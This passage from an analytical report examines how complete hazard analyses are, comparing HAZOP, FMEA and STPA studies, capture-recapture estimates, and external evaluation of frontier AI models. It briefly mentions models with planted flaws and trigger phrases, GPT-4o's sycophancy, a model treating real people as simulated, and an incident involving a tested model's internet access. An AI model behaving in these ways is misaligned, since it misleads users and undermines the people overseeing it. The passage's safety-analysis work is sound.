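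Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the nature of the search. HAZOP is a heuristic that directs people's attention with hints, not an algorithm guaranteed to produce the answer. The quality of the results also varied within a system, and in one case analysts missed more than 40% of the hazards in one subsystem. To judge how much the omissions mattered, he looked at the number of remedies each method had suggested, and at the number of accidents and days of absence from work.

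For a later study, *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy (1988) collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. The study covered four methods: HAZOP, FMEA, a technique for studying operators' errors, and one for studying management failures. For each incident, Suokas and Pyy decided which contributing factors these methods would have identified in an analysis of the whole plant.

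They judged that the methods would have found 55% of the contributors overall. The figure was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and wrong diagnoses of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

Nobody carried out these analyses, so the figures are judgements about what they would have found. The percentages could be too high, because someone who already knows how an accident happened may easily believe that a prompt would have revealed the cause. The differences between the percentages are more informative. They fit the earlier point that guidewords work best where the intended behaviour is physical and well specified, and they suggest that a method that does well on equipment hazards may do less well on hazards in the organisation that runs the equipment.

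*Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* proposed the three measures for general use in 1988. It noted that people often criticised safety analyses as incomplete, but that too little scientific evaluation had been done to show whether the criticism was right. By 2006, Caseley and colleagues knew of no published evidence that industry had used the measures.

### Two hospital teams with 50 failures each

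The two defence contractors ended up with similar logs, but two teams in English hospitals got different results even though they analysed the same process with the same method. For *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) recruited the teams from two hospitals in one National Health Service trust. Each team included doctors, nurses and pharmacists. They analysed how hospitals prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if patients get too much.

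Shebl tried to keep everything else the same. Both teams had the same ground rules and the same start and end points for the process, and the people who led the meetings took no part in the discussion. The teams drew similar maps of the process, with the same basic steps. Each team then listed 50 possible failures, and 17 appeared on both lists.

Shebl gives the overlap as 17%, because 17 failures were on both lists and the lists had 100 entries in total. There were only 83 different failures, so 20% of them were on both lists. Each team found 34% of the failures the other found. The capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of 50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147 failures in total, of which about 64 would be on neither list. This estimate is very rough, because the teams may have divided the same problem differently, and because a failure in the process is not always a hazard to the patient. Still, such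 a small overlap makes it unlikely that either team had found nearly all the failures.

The similar maps help to locate the problem. The teams largely agreed on the steps, but diverged when they had to think of ways in which each step could go wrong. (The membership of the teams may explain some of the difference.)

The two teams also disagreed about which failures mattered most. Their lists of the five highest-ranked failures had none in common. The highest risk priority number the first team gave was 168. A hospital that acted on every failure scored 168 or more would have addressed three failures using the first team's analysis and 34 using the second's.

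*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) then compared the lists with incidents staff had reported to the trust between January 2006 and January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were cases where the prescriber had chosen the wrong route for giving the drug.

An omitted dose is an ordinary failure, and a HAZOP team would have thought of it at once by applying the guideword "no" to "give the drug". Neither team listed omission as a failure, though one mentioned that a patient might get no dose as a possible effect of an unclear change to the prescription. The teams met in 2009, so the trust had records of these incidents at about that time. The teams could probably have closed this gap by reading those records, and Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams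 use such sources as well as their own experience.

The 59% is a weak estimate of how much the teams found. It rests on 22 incidents, and reporting systems capture few of the errors that occur. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which such systems detected only about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records, and another in which voluntary reports picked up 1% of prescribing errors. The figure also counts incidents rather than types of incident, so omitted doses, which were frequent, lower it, but common failures are the ones one would most expect a team to list.

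Shebl and colleagues also invited 56 other staff to review the analysis, and three consultants replied. One of them pointed out several failures that the two teams had missed, including not checking for allergies and not recording the patient's weight.

### Analyses that came before accidents

Accident investigators can check a hazard analysis against the accident it was meant to prevent. Kaszniak (2010) did this in *Oversights and omissions in process hazard analyses*, using past investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board, where he worked. He describes problems that left hazards "either undetected or unappreciated", although US rules had required such analyses for certain dangerous processes since the early 1990s.

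MacGregor's *Results Matter* summarises an earlier version of this work, which covered 21 serious incidents between 1998 and 2008 in which 39 people died and 282 were injured. The most common failing in the hazard analyses was that they had not identified credible causes.

This is good evidence that omissions can contribute to fatal accidents, but it does not show how common omissions are. Plants with poor analyses are presumably more likely to have accidents, so they are over-represented in a sample of accidents. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plants have an analysis with a serious omission, and that 10% of these plants have a major accident, compared with 1% of the others. There will be 10 accidents at plants with an omission and 9 at the rest. An investigator would find a serious omission at 53% of the plants that had accidents, although only 10% of all the plants had one.

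An accident also does not prove that the analysts missed anything. Baybutt (2003), in *On the Ability of Process Hazard Analysis to Identify Accidents*, lists other explanations. The scenario may have been outside the study's scope, or the team may have discussed it and judged it not credible or not serious. Managers may have rejected the recommendation, or accepted it and not yet finished the work. Only some of these are failures to identify a hazard, so an investigator has to read the analysis records before counting the accident as a miss.

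MacGregor accepts that the analyses in the accident sample may have been unusually poor, and he tried to find out how ordinary ones compare. He took three HAZOP studies of oil and gas facilities whose owners were satisfied with the results, and analysed the same drawings with a method he prefers, called Process Flow Failure Modes. At a heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP had listed 58 different causes of trouble and his method produced 93. At a gas well, the HAZOP had listed 67 and his method produced 119.

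The ratios, 63% and 56%, compare the lengths of the two lists. He treats them as a measure of how much HAZOP found, but he did not match the causes one by one, and he is arguing for the rival method. For one section of the heavy-oil facility, the HAZOP list was longer and the ratio was 115%, which is too high to be the share of causes that HAZOP found.

The kinds of omission are more useful. The HAZOP at the heavy-oil facility had no entries for failures that affect the whole site, such as a loss of power or of the compressed air that drives the instruments. His own list, prepared from the drawings, lacked five causes that the HAZOP team knew from operating and maintaining the equipment. This supports Kletz's warning that some dangers cannot be read from the diagram.

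Practitioners still report similar weaknesses. A 2025 article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists ten common oversights. One is dismissing a severe scenario because it would take two failures at the same time, even though past disasters have often involved several at once. The article gives no figures for how often teams make these mistakes.

### Running the same checks on AI systems

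Some results described earlier are partial checks of this kind for AI, although the researchers mostly had other aims. In Suokas's terms, the most thorough document in the first version of the MIT AI Risk Repository had a reliability of about 70%. Microsoft's year of red teaming was closer to a test of validity, because it compared earlier predictions with how real systems behaved.

Anthropic's audits have an advantage over all the conventional studies because the researchers knew how many flaws they had planted in the models, but they could not count any other flaws the models had.

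These examples do not include two independent hazard analyses of the same AI product, but a developer could arrange such a comparison. The developer would give two teams the same version of the model, the same description of its intended use and the same documents. The teams would work without contact, and an outsider would then match the hazards on their lists. Carlucci and colleagues' three analyses of a coding agent are not independent, because the same people did all three.

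Matching hazards would be harder than it was for the defence equipment. Suppose one team writes "sycophancy", and the other writes "praises a reckless business plan", "agrees with a patient who wants to stop taking medicine" and "encourages a delusion". An auditor could count one match, three or none. If each team lists 30 hazards and a strict auditor finds 15 matches, the estimated total is 60 and each team appears to have found half. If a lenient auditor finds 25, the estimate falls to 36 and each team's apparent share rises to 83%. The developer would have to set the matching rules before anyone saw the lists.

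Capture-recapture also assumes a definite number of hazards. That is roughly true of a narrow tool, such as the one that pays refunds. For a general-purpose assistant, analysts can keep dividing "harmful advice" into smaller categories, so the total depends on where they stop. The unmatched entries would still be useful, as they were for the Ministry of Defence, even if the estimate meant little.

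Suokas's coverage measure has a similar restriction, because it requires people to agree on which hazards belong to the method's search pattern. They can do this for a refund message, but hardly for everything that falls under "other than the intended reply".

Validity may be easier to measure for AI than for conventional systems. Caseley and colleagues point out that a system may be scrapped before its accidents have revealed all its hazards. A widely used AI model, however, produces incidents within days or weeks. Before release, a developer could give an outsider a dated copy of its hazard list, and the outsider could later check which incidents were of types on the list. The results would depend on which incidents came to light, so the developer's own logs would be a better source than news reports.

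An outsider making such a check would need Baybutt's distinctions and would have to record whether the developer had missed each hazard, listed it without testing for it, or knowingly accepted it. In a simple count, GPT-4o's sycophancy would be a success for OpenAI's list, although the company had no test for it. AISI's incident would be harder to classify, because the testers had accepted the internet connection but not foreseen the attacks.

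The outsider would also need a way to handle vague entries. "Harmful reply" matches almost every incident, so a list with only that entry could score close to 100%. The outsider could give credit only for entries specific enough to have led to a particular test or control.

None of Suokas's measures counts wrong or useless entries, so a team can raise its score by listing more. This matters when software produces the list. Pasman and Rogers report that people judged only about 10–30% of the scenarios from HAZID, an early program for automating HAZOP, to be correct and useful, though developers of other programs claim much better results. Language models can now produce hundreds of loss scenarios, and anyone checking their work should report how many entries were correct and useful as well as how many hazards they caught.

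## How much weight can the analysts' competence and independence bear?

The two hospital teams analysed the same process with the same method and still listed mostly different failures. The choice of analysts matters, so people who write safety cases often describe the analysts as well as the method, and argue that competent and independent analysts would have noticed a serious omission.

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Hazard identification* (2024), a government guide for oil, gas and geothermal sites, recommends:

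- a facilitator who knows the chosen technique and can make sure that everyone is heard;
- engineers and designers;
- workers who know the site and its history, such as operators and maintenance staff;
- an independent check of the hazards that the team has identified.

The guide also advises judging workers' contributions by their knowledge rather than their seniority. It points out that people from different groups may together find hazards that no group would see alone. In the small plant with the stirred reactor, the designer knows that a one-way valve is there to prevent reverse flow. A fitter might know that the valve sticks when product dries inside it, and an operator might know that the night shift stops the pump while the reactor is still under pressure. They need all three facts to see how the storage tank could fill with reacting liquid.

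The analysts' competence and independence support different inferences. Their competence is a reason to expect that they recognised the hazards their profession already knows about, but a much weaker reason to expect that they thought of a kind of hazard nobody has encountered.

A mixed team is a reason to think people looked at the system from several viewpoints, provided its members spoke. Minutes usually show who attended, but one confident manager can do most of the talking, which is why WorkSafe warns against letting individuals dominate the discussion.

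Calling a reviewer independent can mean that they have little reason to suppress an awkward finding, or that they may not share the assumptions that led the team to overlook something. A reviewer can have one of these qualities without the other. A consultant from another firm has no stake in the project's deadline but may have learned from the same textbooks as the team. An employee from a distant department may think very differently but report to the same director. A safety case that describes a reviewer only as "independent" therefore does not establish either quality, and WorkSafe's guide gives no test of how independent its quality check should be.

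### Do better teams produce better lists?

*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) examines 16 HAZOP studies of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia. The researchers compared the safeguards in each team's worksheets with those drawn on the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams. The safeguards were control systems, alarms that require someone to act, automatic safety functions, and mechanical devices such as pressure relief valves. This comparison was possible because the diagrams provide a total for safeguards, which nobody has for hazards.

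Completeness varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the team applied the method. It also tended to improve when teams repeated a study.

This is evidence that the leader matters, but it concerns a different kind of omission. Missing a relief valve makes the plant look more dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of missing a hazard. Finding a valve on a drawing also depends more on care than on imagination. The comparison was not an experiment, so experienced facilitators may have had better drawings to work from. Teams that repeat a study can build on the earlier worksheets, which could explain the improvement even if the people had not changed.

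The result fits the modest inference that competent people recognise and record what is already known. Even this inference has limits, because the two defence contractors had similarly qualified engineers, yet each missed hazards that the other listed.

### Competence without veterans

A chemical plant can usually find an operator with 20 years' experience of similar equipment, but nobody has that kind of experience with a frontier model. For a new site that has no workforce yet, WorkSafe suggests involving workers from a similar one. The nearest equivalent for a new model would be people who tested or monitored its predecessor. They know a great deal, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly, as AISI's judgement about internet access did before the July 2026 incident.

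The relevant knowledge is also divided among professions. A biologist can judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, and a security specialist can judge whether its attack on a network is realistic. Machine-learning researchers know how training might produce a tendency, and safety engineers know how to organise and record a search.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditing organisations without all the necessary expertise could subcontract or form consortia. This would fill the gaps, but it could lose the benefit of having everyone in one room. If each subcontractor writes a separate chapter, the security specialist may know that a test has an open internet connection, and the researcher may know that the model tends to treat real people as simulated, without anyone putting the two facts together.

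Specialists also divide the subject in different ways. Brundage and colleagues place loss of human control under unintended behaviour, along with accidents such as deleted files, but note that other classifications treat loss of control as a separate category. Whether a team includes a specialist in loss of control might therefore depend on which classification it was organised around.

A good record of predictions would be the most direct evidence of competence, but AI experts have few recorded predictions to score. The examples so far are not encouraging, since emergent misalignment surprised specialists and Microsoft's first list of agent failures was only partly right. These cases may make experts look more ignorant than they are, because expected results attract less attention.

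With so few predictions, even a good score would mean little. Suppose 20 people each predict whether ten behaviours will appear in the next model, and all of them are guessing. For any one person, the chance of getting at least eight right is:

(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 5.5%

The chance that at least one of the 20 will do so is 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. A developer that chose its experts by this test would probably pick a lucky guesser. With 100 predictions each, a guesser would have almost no chance of getting 80 right. Developers could build a record of that length by asking analysts to write down, before each release, which behaviours they expect and how often. The predictions would have to be specific, since "the model will sometimes mislead users" is almost certain to come true.

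### What outside testers are able to see

According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models. Developers face a trade-off between competence and independence, because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that wants to release it. Companies do most of the analysis themselves and invite some outsiders to check or add to it.

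The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes three uses for outside assessments: confirming the developer's claims, testing them by independent methods, and adding expertise. According to the Forum, confirmation includes checking whether the developer's own assessment is complete, but a reviewer who starts with the developer's categories may easily miss the same hazards the developer missed. A tester who starts with a different method has a better chance of finding a hazard that nobody at the company thought to look for.

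How much that tester finds depends on their access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
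| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine the model's internal activity and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users as of December 2025, and only a few had early or privileged access. Information about training can matter as much as access to the model. For example, a tester who could read the training data might find the trigger phrase from the emergent misalignment experiments in an afternoon.

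Outside testers also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that testers generally get days instead of weeks, and that AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. By comparison, the nine experts who wrote the computer-vision checklist took a year. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to notice something odd, design a new test for it and repeat the test, which is how testers are most likely to find an unlisted hazard.

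Developers have reasons to limit access. Testers could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and those who work for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Staff also have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these problems with measures from other industries, such as restricted accounts, reading rooms and a designated contact person.

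The tester's secrets are also at risk. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report on this problem led by Andrew Trask of OpenMined. When outsiders test a model over a company's own connection, they hand over their questions in readable form. The company could then train a later model on those questions, deliberately or by accident, and the next test would reveal less. Testers could avoid this by running the model themselves, but Trask and his co-authors know of no company that has handed over a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

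### Who hires them, and who can publish

Even a tester who finds a hazard may be unable to report it. Brundage and colleagues describe assessments done under one-off, confidential contracts, in which developers can substantially influence the timing, the scope and what the testers publish. Some published summaries do not name the testers. Testers also depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes on their funding.

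These arrangements make it less certain that nobody suppressed a finding, though they don't show that anybody did. A tester who hopes to be invited to the next evaluation has a reason to describe an ambiguous result gently, and outsiders usually can't tell whether this happened.

Financial auditing has long had the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. There are even fewer frontier developers than large companies that need auditors, so an AI evaluator could easily come to depend on one or two developers.

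According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. Evaluators who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell the US Commerce Department within 72 hours, which would make it harder for companies to suppress those findings. The payment rule is weaker protection, because a company can pay the full fee for a critical assessment and hire a different evaluator next time.

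An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that companies pay into a shared fund instead, since philanthropic support has been unpredictable and insufficient. This would make each evaluator less dependent on a single client, though the industry would still be paying.

Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Such moves are common enough to appear in the literature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, credits 18 writers and advisers, of whom one writer has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but in a small field it is hard to find experts who have never worked for a developer and do not expect to.

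In September 2026, California's governor signed a law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, as Johnson reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the year. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that it sets no deadline for completing the audits. A company could soon truthfully state in its safety case that it has an external auditor before that auditor has examined anything.

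### Evaluators inside the company

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would go further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent verification organisations. None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

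Embedded evaluators would have more time and could see things that no test of a finished model would reveal. For example, they might notice that staff approve an agent's code without reading it, one of the hazards in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a coding agent. If the law protected these evaluators, the company could not replace them for giving bad news.

The arrangement would do less about shared assumptions. Evaluators who work with a company's engineers every day learn the system well, but they may also come to see it as the engineers do. The government could rotate evaluators between companies, or ask someone who has never worked at the company to write a separate hazard list before reading the company's.

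Experts disagree about whether a government could staff such a scheme. Brundage and colleagues think most governments struggle to recruit and retain specialists and to keep up with the technology, so they prefer private auditors under public supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. It also warns that a mandatory government evaluation has force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with releases.

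Both positions are plausible, and the answer may depend on the hazard. Governments already employ people who know about weapons and have access to classified information. They have no similar advantage in spotting, say, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users.

None of these arrangements would let an outside test prove that a system is safe. AISI considers the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify safety, and describes them as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses.

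### Language models as analysts

Companies can also supplement their human analysts with language models. In an early experiment, Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT to help with an STPA of a water heater. They described the heater in short sentences and asked whether particular commands, such as a controller switching on the heater too early, could make the outgoing water hotter than 90°C or cause another listed danger. They then judged the answers themselves.

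| Version of the heater | Questions | Answers with something useful | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| With added valves | 28 | 20 | 14 |
| Most complex | 44 | 25 | 29 |
| Total | 78 | 50 (64%) | 46 (59%) |

Such help could mislead a team. For example, ChatGPT correctly answered that opening the inflow valve too early would not overheat the water, but it wrongly added that the valve has no effect on the temperature of the outgoing water. Incoming water cools the tank, so an analyst who believed ChatGPT's claim might overlook the danger of the valve failing to open.

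ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3, and current models are so much more capable that these error rates are now mainly of historical interest. However, the wording of Diemert and Weber's prompt is still relevant. They told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events apart from those they had listed. When they left this sentence out in preliminary trials, ChatGPT suggested others, such as the water in the tank freezing. They had good reason to keep the experiment narrow, but a team that wants a more complete hazard list should leave the sentence out.

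More recent uses, such as Carlucci and colleagues' generation of loss scenarios, are much larger. In Anthropic's tests with planted flaws, combining many investigations worked much better than relying on a single one, so a team that runs a model only once probably gets much less from it than it could.

Language models used as analysts have broad knowledge of published hazards and, unlike HAZOP teams, do not tire after half a day. This makes them a good substitute for an absent specialist who would have asked an obvious question. They are less useful in place of the fitter who knows that a valve sticks, unless somebody has written that down and given it to them.

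The independence of models used as analysts needs the same scrutiny as a person's. A model has no career to protect, but somebody chooses its instructions, decides which of its answers to keep, and describes the system to it. If the description leaves out an open internet connection, the model will probably analyse a system without one. A developer that uses one of its own models to analyse a related one also has to consider whether the two share weaknesses. An outside evaluator could reduce these problems by choosing a different company's model and writing the instructions, but would still need the developer's logs and design documents to describe the system accurately.

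## Do several techniques close each other's gaps?

Using a different company's model as the analyst is one way to make a second search differ from the first. Engineers more often add another technique, such as an STPA after a HAZOP. Each technique directs attention to different things, so a team using one may catch a hazard that a team using another missed.

A developer could combine several searches, none of them excellent, and claim a nearly complete list of hazards, but only if a hazard that escapes one search is no more likely than any other to escape the next. Suppose each of three searches misses 20% of the hazards. If the misses are unrelated, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the hazards escape the first two searches, and only 0.8% escape all three.

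### Two workshops at one clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two techniques at a London service where pharmacists look after patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Patients have a blood test every six to eight weeks, and the pharmacist then sets the next dose.

One group of five people used the structured what-if technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator asks what would happen if each step of the work went wrong. Another group of five used a version of FMEA adapted for health care. Both workshops took place on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

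| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks on the group's list | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches differ because one entry sometimes corresponded to two on the other list.)

Fewer than half of the risks on each list had even a partial match on the other. The differences included serious risks. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 of the risks it wanted to analyse further. None of these had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match at all, such as recording the wrong dose.

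These results support using both techniques, since either group alone would have missed a lot. But they do not show that the techniques caused the difference, because the groups also had different people and the FMEA group had three times as long. Potts and colleagues matched the groups by profession, with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer in each, but five other people might have produced a different list with the same technique.

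The two hospital teams in Shebl's study both used FMEA, and each found 34% of the failures that the other found. If partial matches count as half, the SWIFT group found 32% of the FMEA group's risks, and the FMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's. So changing both the technique and the people led to about as much disagreement as changing only the people. The studies covered different work and matched entries by different rules, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little reason to attribute most of the difference to the techniques.

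An experiment could separate the two effects by having at least two teams use each technique on the same system. The clinic couldn't do this because it had only enough eligible staff for two groups of five.

### What both groups left out

Potts and colleagues also had evidence about the clinic from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and governance board meetings. This evidence suggested that communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, was a major source of danger. Both groups largely missed it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. Nor did anyone mention that a patient's own paper record might disagree with the electronic one.

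The shared diagram explains some of these omissions. It covered only the work the clinic controlled, whereas the incident investigations and interviews suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services. With both techniques, the analysts worked through the diagram step by step, so neither technique led them to risks outside it.

Potts and colleagues estimated that there were about 190 risks in total, using capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists. The two lists together contain about 110 different risks, so roughly 80 would be on neither. The estimate probably still leaves out many of the risks outside the diagram, where neither group was likely to look.

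### FMEA, fault trees and STPA

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) separated the effect of the technique from the effect of the team more carefully in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups, which analysed the doors of a train, the anti-lock brakes of a car and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Each group used a different technique on each system, so every group used every technique.

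| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Average share of all the types of requirement reported | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

The students did best with STPA, though it took them longest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted software safety requirements, such as a rule that the train must not move with its doors open, rather than hazards. The three shares in the top row add up to 100%, which suggests that the researchers combined the three lists without removing duplicates. If so, the row ranks the techniques but does not show how much their results overlapped.

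The types of requirement are more useful here. They include protection against a missing input, a wrong output or missing feedback. On average, the STPA results lacked 30% of the types that appeared in anyone's results, so the other techniques added something. But the shares of types found with STPA and FMEA add up to 133%, so at least a third of the types appeared in both. The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, so this is only modest evidence about professional teams.

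Few professional teams seem to make such comparisons. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, of which 12 used two techniques. Most of these 12 combined FMEA with fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes, so somebody must already have thought of the event. This pair can therefore add many causes to a list without adding any new kind of accident.

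One study in the review applied both FMEA and STPA to radiosurgery, which treats a small target with a precise dose of radiation. The FMEA listed 132 failure modes, and the STPA listed 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them. These totals count different things, so they don't show how much the two analyses overlap. Hindmarsh and colleagues expect the two techniques to identify different causes and safeguards because they are based on different theories of how accidents happen.

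*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* gives an example of such a difference. The researchers analysed a robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. With SHARD, the guideword method, they found mostly technical and procedural problems, such as a step that starts too early or a wrong calibration value. With STPA, they found predictable human behaviour that could become dangerous, such as a patient confirming an instruction before understanding it. However, they applied both methods to the same model of the X-ray procedure, which they note came from expert input and not from watching a robot in use. If real patients do something the model leaves out, both analyses may miss it.

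### Why misses coincide

The mathematics of this problem comes from software engineering. Some engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that even versions from teams that never communicate should tend to fail on the same inputs, because some are harder to handle than others. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then applied it to the search for faults in a single program, and the same reasoning works for hazards.

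Let aᵢ be the chance that a team using technique A misses hazard i, and bᵢ the chance that a team using technique B misses it. If the teams work without contact, the chance that both miss this hazard is aᵢ × bᵢ. Averaging over all the hazards gives:

joint miss rate = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the hazards that are hard to find with A also tend to be hard to find with B. It is zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if the hazards that are hard to find with one technique tend to be easy to find with the other. The usual calculation, such as 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, leaves out the covariance.

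If both teams use the same technique, a and b are equal and the covariance becomes the variance of a. That variance is positive unless every hazard is equally hard to find, so a second team with the same technique will almost always add less than the simple multiplication suggests, even if the teams are kept strictly apart.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a well-known test of the idea. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (who later developed STPA) obtained 27 versions of a program from different programmers and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. These shared failures reduced the benefit of diversity, but voting groups of three versions were still on average about ten times as reliable as a single version.

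### A short list that looks complete

Suppose a system has 100 hazards. With either of two techniques, a team has a 5% chance of missing each of 80 easy hazards and a 90% chance of missing each of 20 hard ones. The average miss rate is:

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 22%

Each team therefore expects to find 78 hazards. If the misses were unrelated, about 100 × 0.22² = 4.8 hazards would escape both teams. The true expectation is:

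80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.9² = 0.2 + 16.2 = 16.4

Nearly all of these are hard hazards. A hazard that one team has missed is probably a hard one, so the chance that the other team also misses it rises from 22% to about 75%.

The teams don't know that there are 100 hazards. They see only their lists, which on average have 78 hazards each, 72.4 in common and 83.6 combined. The capture-recapture estimate from these expected counts is 78 × 78 ÷ 72.4 ≈ 84, so the combined list looks complete even though about 16 hazards are missing.

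The table compares this case with two others in which each team also finds 78 hazards. In the last column, each technique has its own 20 hard hazards, which are easy to find with the other.

| Expected number of hazards | Same hard hazards | Unrelated misses | Different hard hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 72.4 | 60.8 | 58.0 |
| On at least one list | 83.6 | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| On neither list | 16.4 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
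| Estimated total | 84 | 100 | 105 |

A reviewer who sees only the two lists could easily draw the wrong conclusion, because the teams agree most when they share a blind spot and least when their combined list is nearly complete. Large differences between two lists, as at the warfarin clinic, show that neither list was adequate alone, but the combined list may still be good.

A third technique with the same weaknesses would find fewer than two new hazards, leaving about 14.6 unfound. The team might take so few new finds as a sign that it had found almost everything.

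### Techniques with different weaknesses

Negative covariance does occur. Littlewood and colleagues used data from an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 students looked for faults by reading the code and 36 others by running tests. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each of two programs, so they could measure how often each method missed each one. In one program, 15% of the code readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault. For another fault, the figures were 81% and 28%.

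| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate, reading | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Average miss rate, testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Joint miss rate if misses were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Expected joint miss rate, one reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Expected joint miss rate, two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Expected joint miss rate, two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |

In both programs, one reader and one tester would be expected to miss fewer faults than two people using the same method. In the second program, they would do even better than multiplying the two methods' overall miss rates suggests. These results were calculated from the miss rates for each fault, because the participants did not work in pairs. The experimenters had also chosen faults that people could find by either method, so the data include no faults that a method cannot find at all. In a real hazard analysis,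 there is no guarantee that the methods used can find every hazard.

Searching once with technique A and once with technique B never gives a higher joint miss rate than the average of the rates for searching twice with A and searching twice with B. This is because (aᵢ − bᵢ)² cannot be negative, so aᵢ × bᵢ is never more than the average of aᵢ² and bᵢ². A team with no reason to prefer either technique should therefore use both.

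A weak technique is not always worth adding. Suppose a strong technique misses 10% of every kind of hazard and a weak one misses 50%. Two strong searches would together miss 1%, whereas one strong and one weak would miss 5%. A weak technique is most useful when it makes a particular group of hazards much easier to find.

### What analyses of an AI system share

A developer might apply HAZOP to an assistant's tools, FMEA to its training pipeline and STPA to the company, and then hire a red team to attack the model. These four searches may all rely on the same information, even though they look quite different.

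| Shared by all the analyses | What they could all miss | A change that might help |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the system | A network connection or permission that the description leaves out | One team inspects the running system before reading the description |
| A list of threats | Harm too small or too unusual to be on the list | One team starts from users' complaints |
| Staff | A danger that people in the company have come to see as normal | Outsiders write their own list before seeing the company's |
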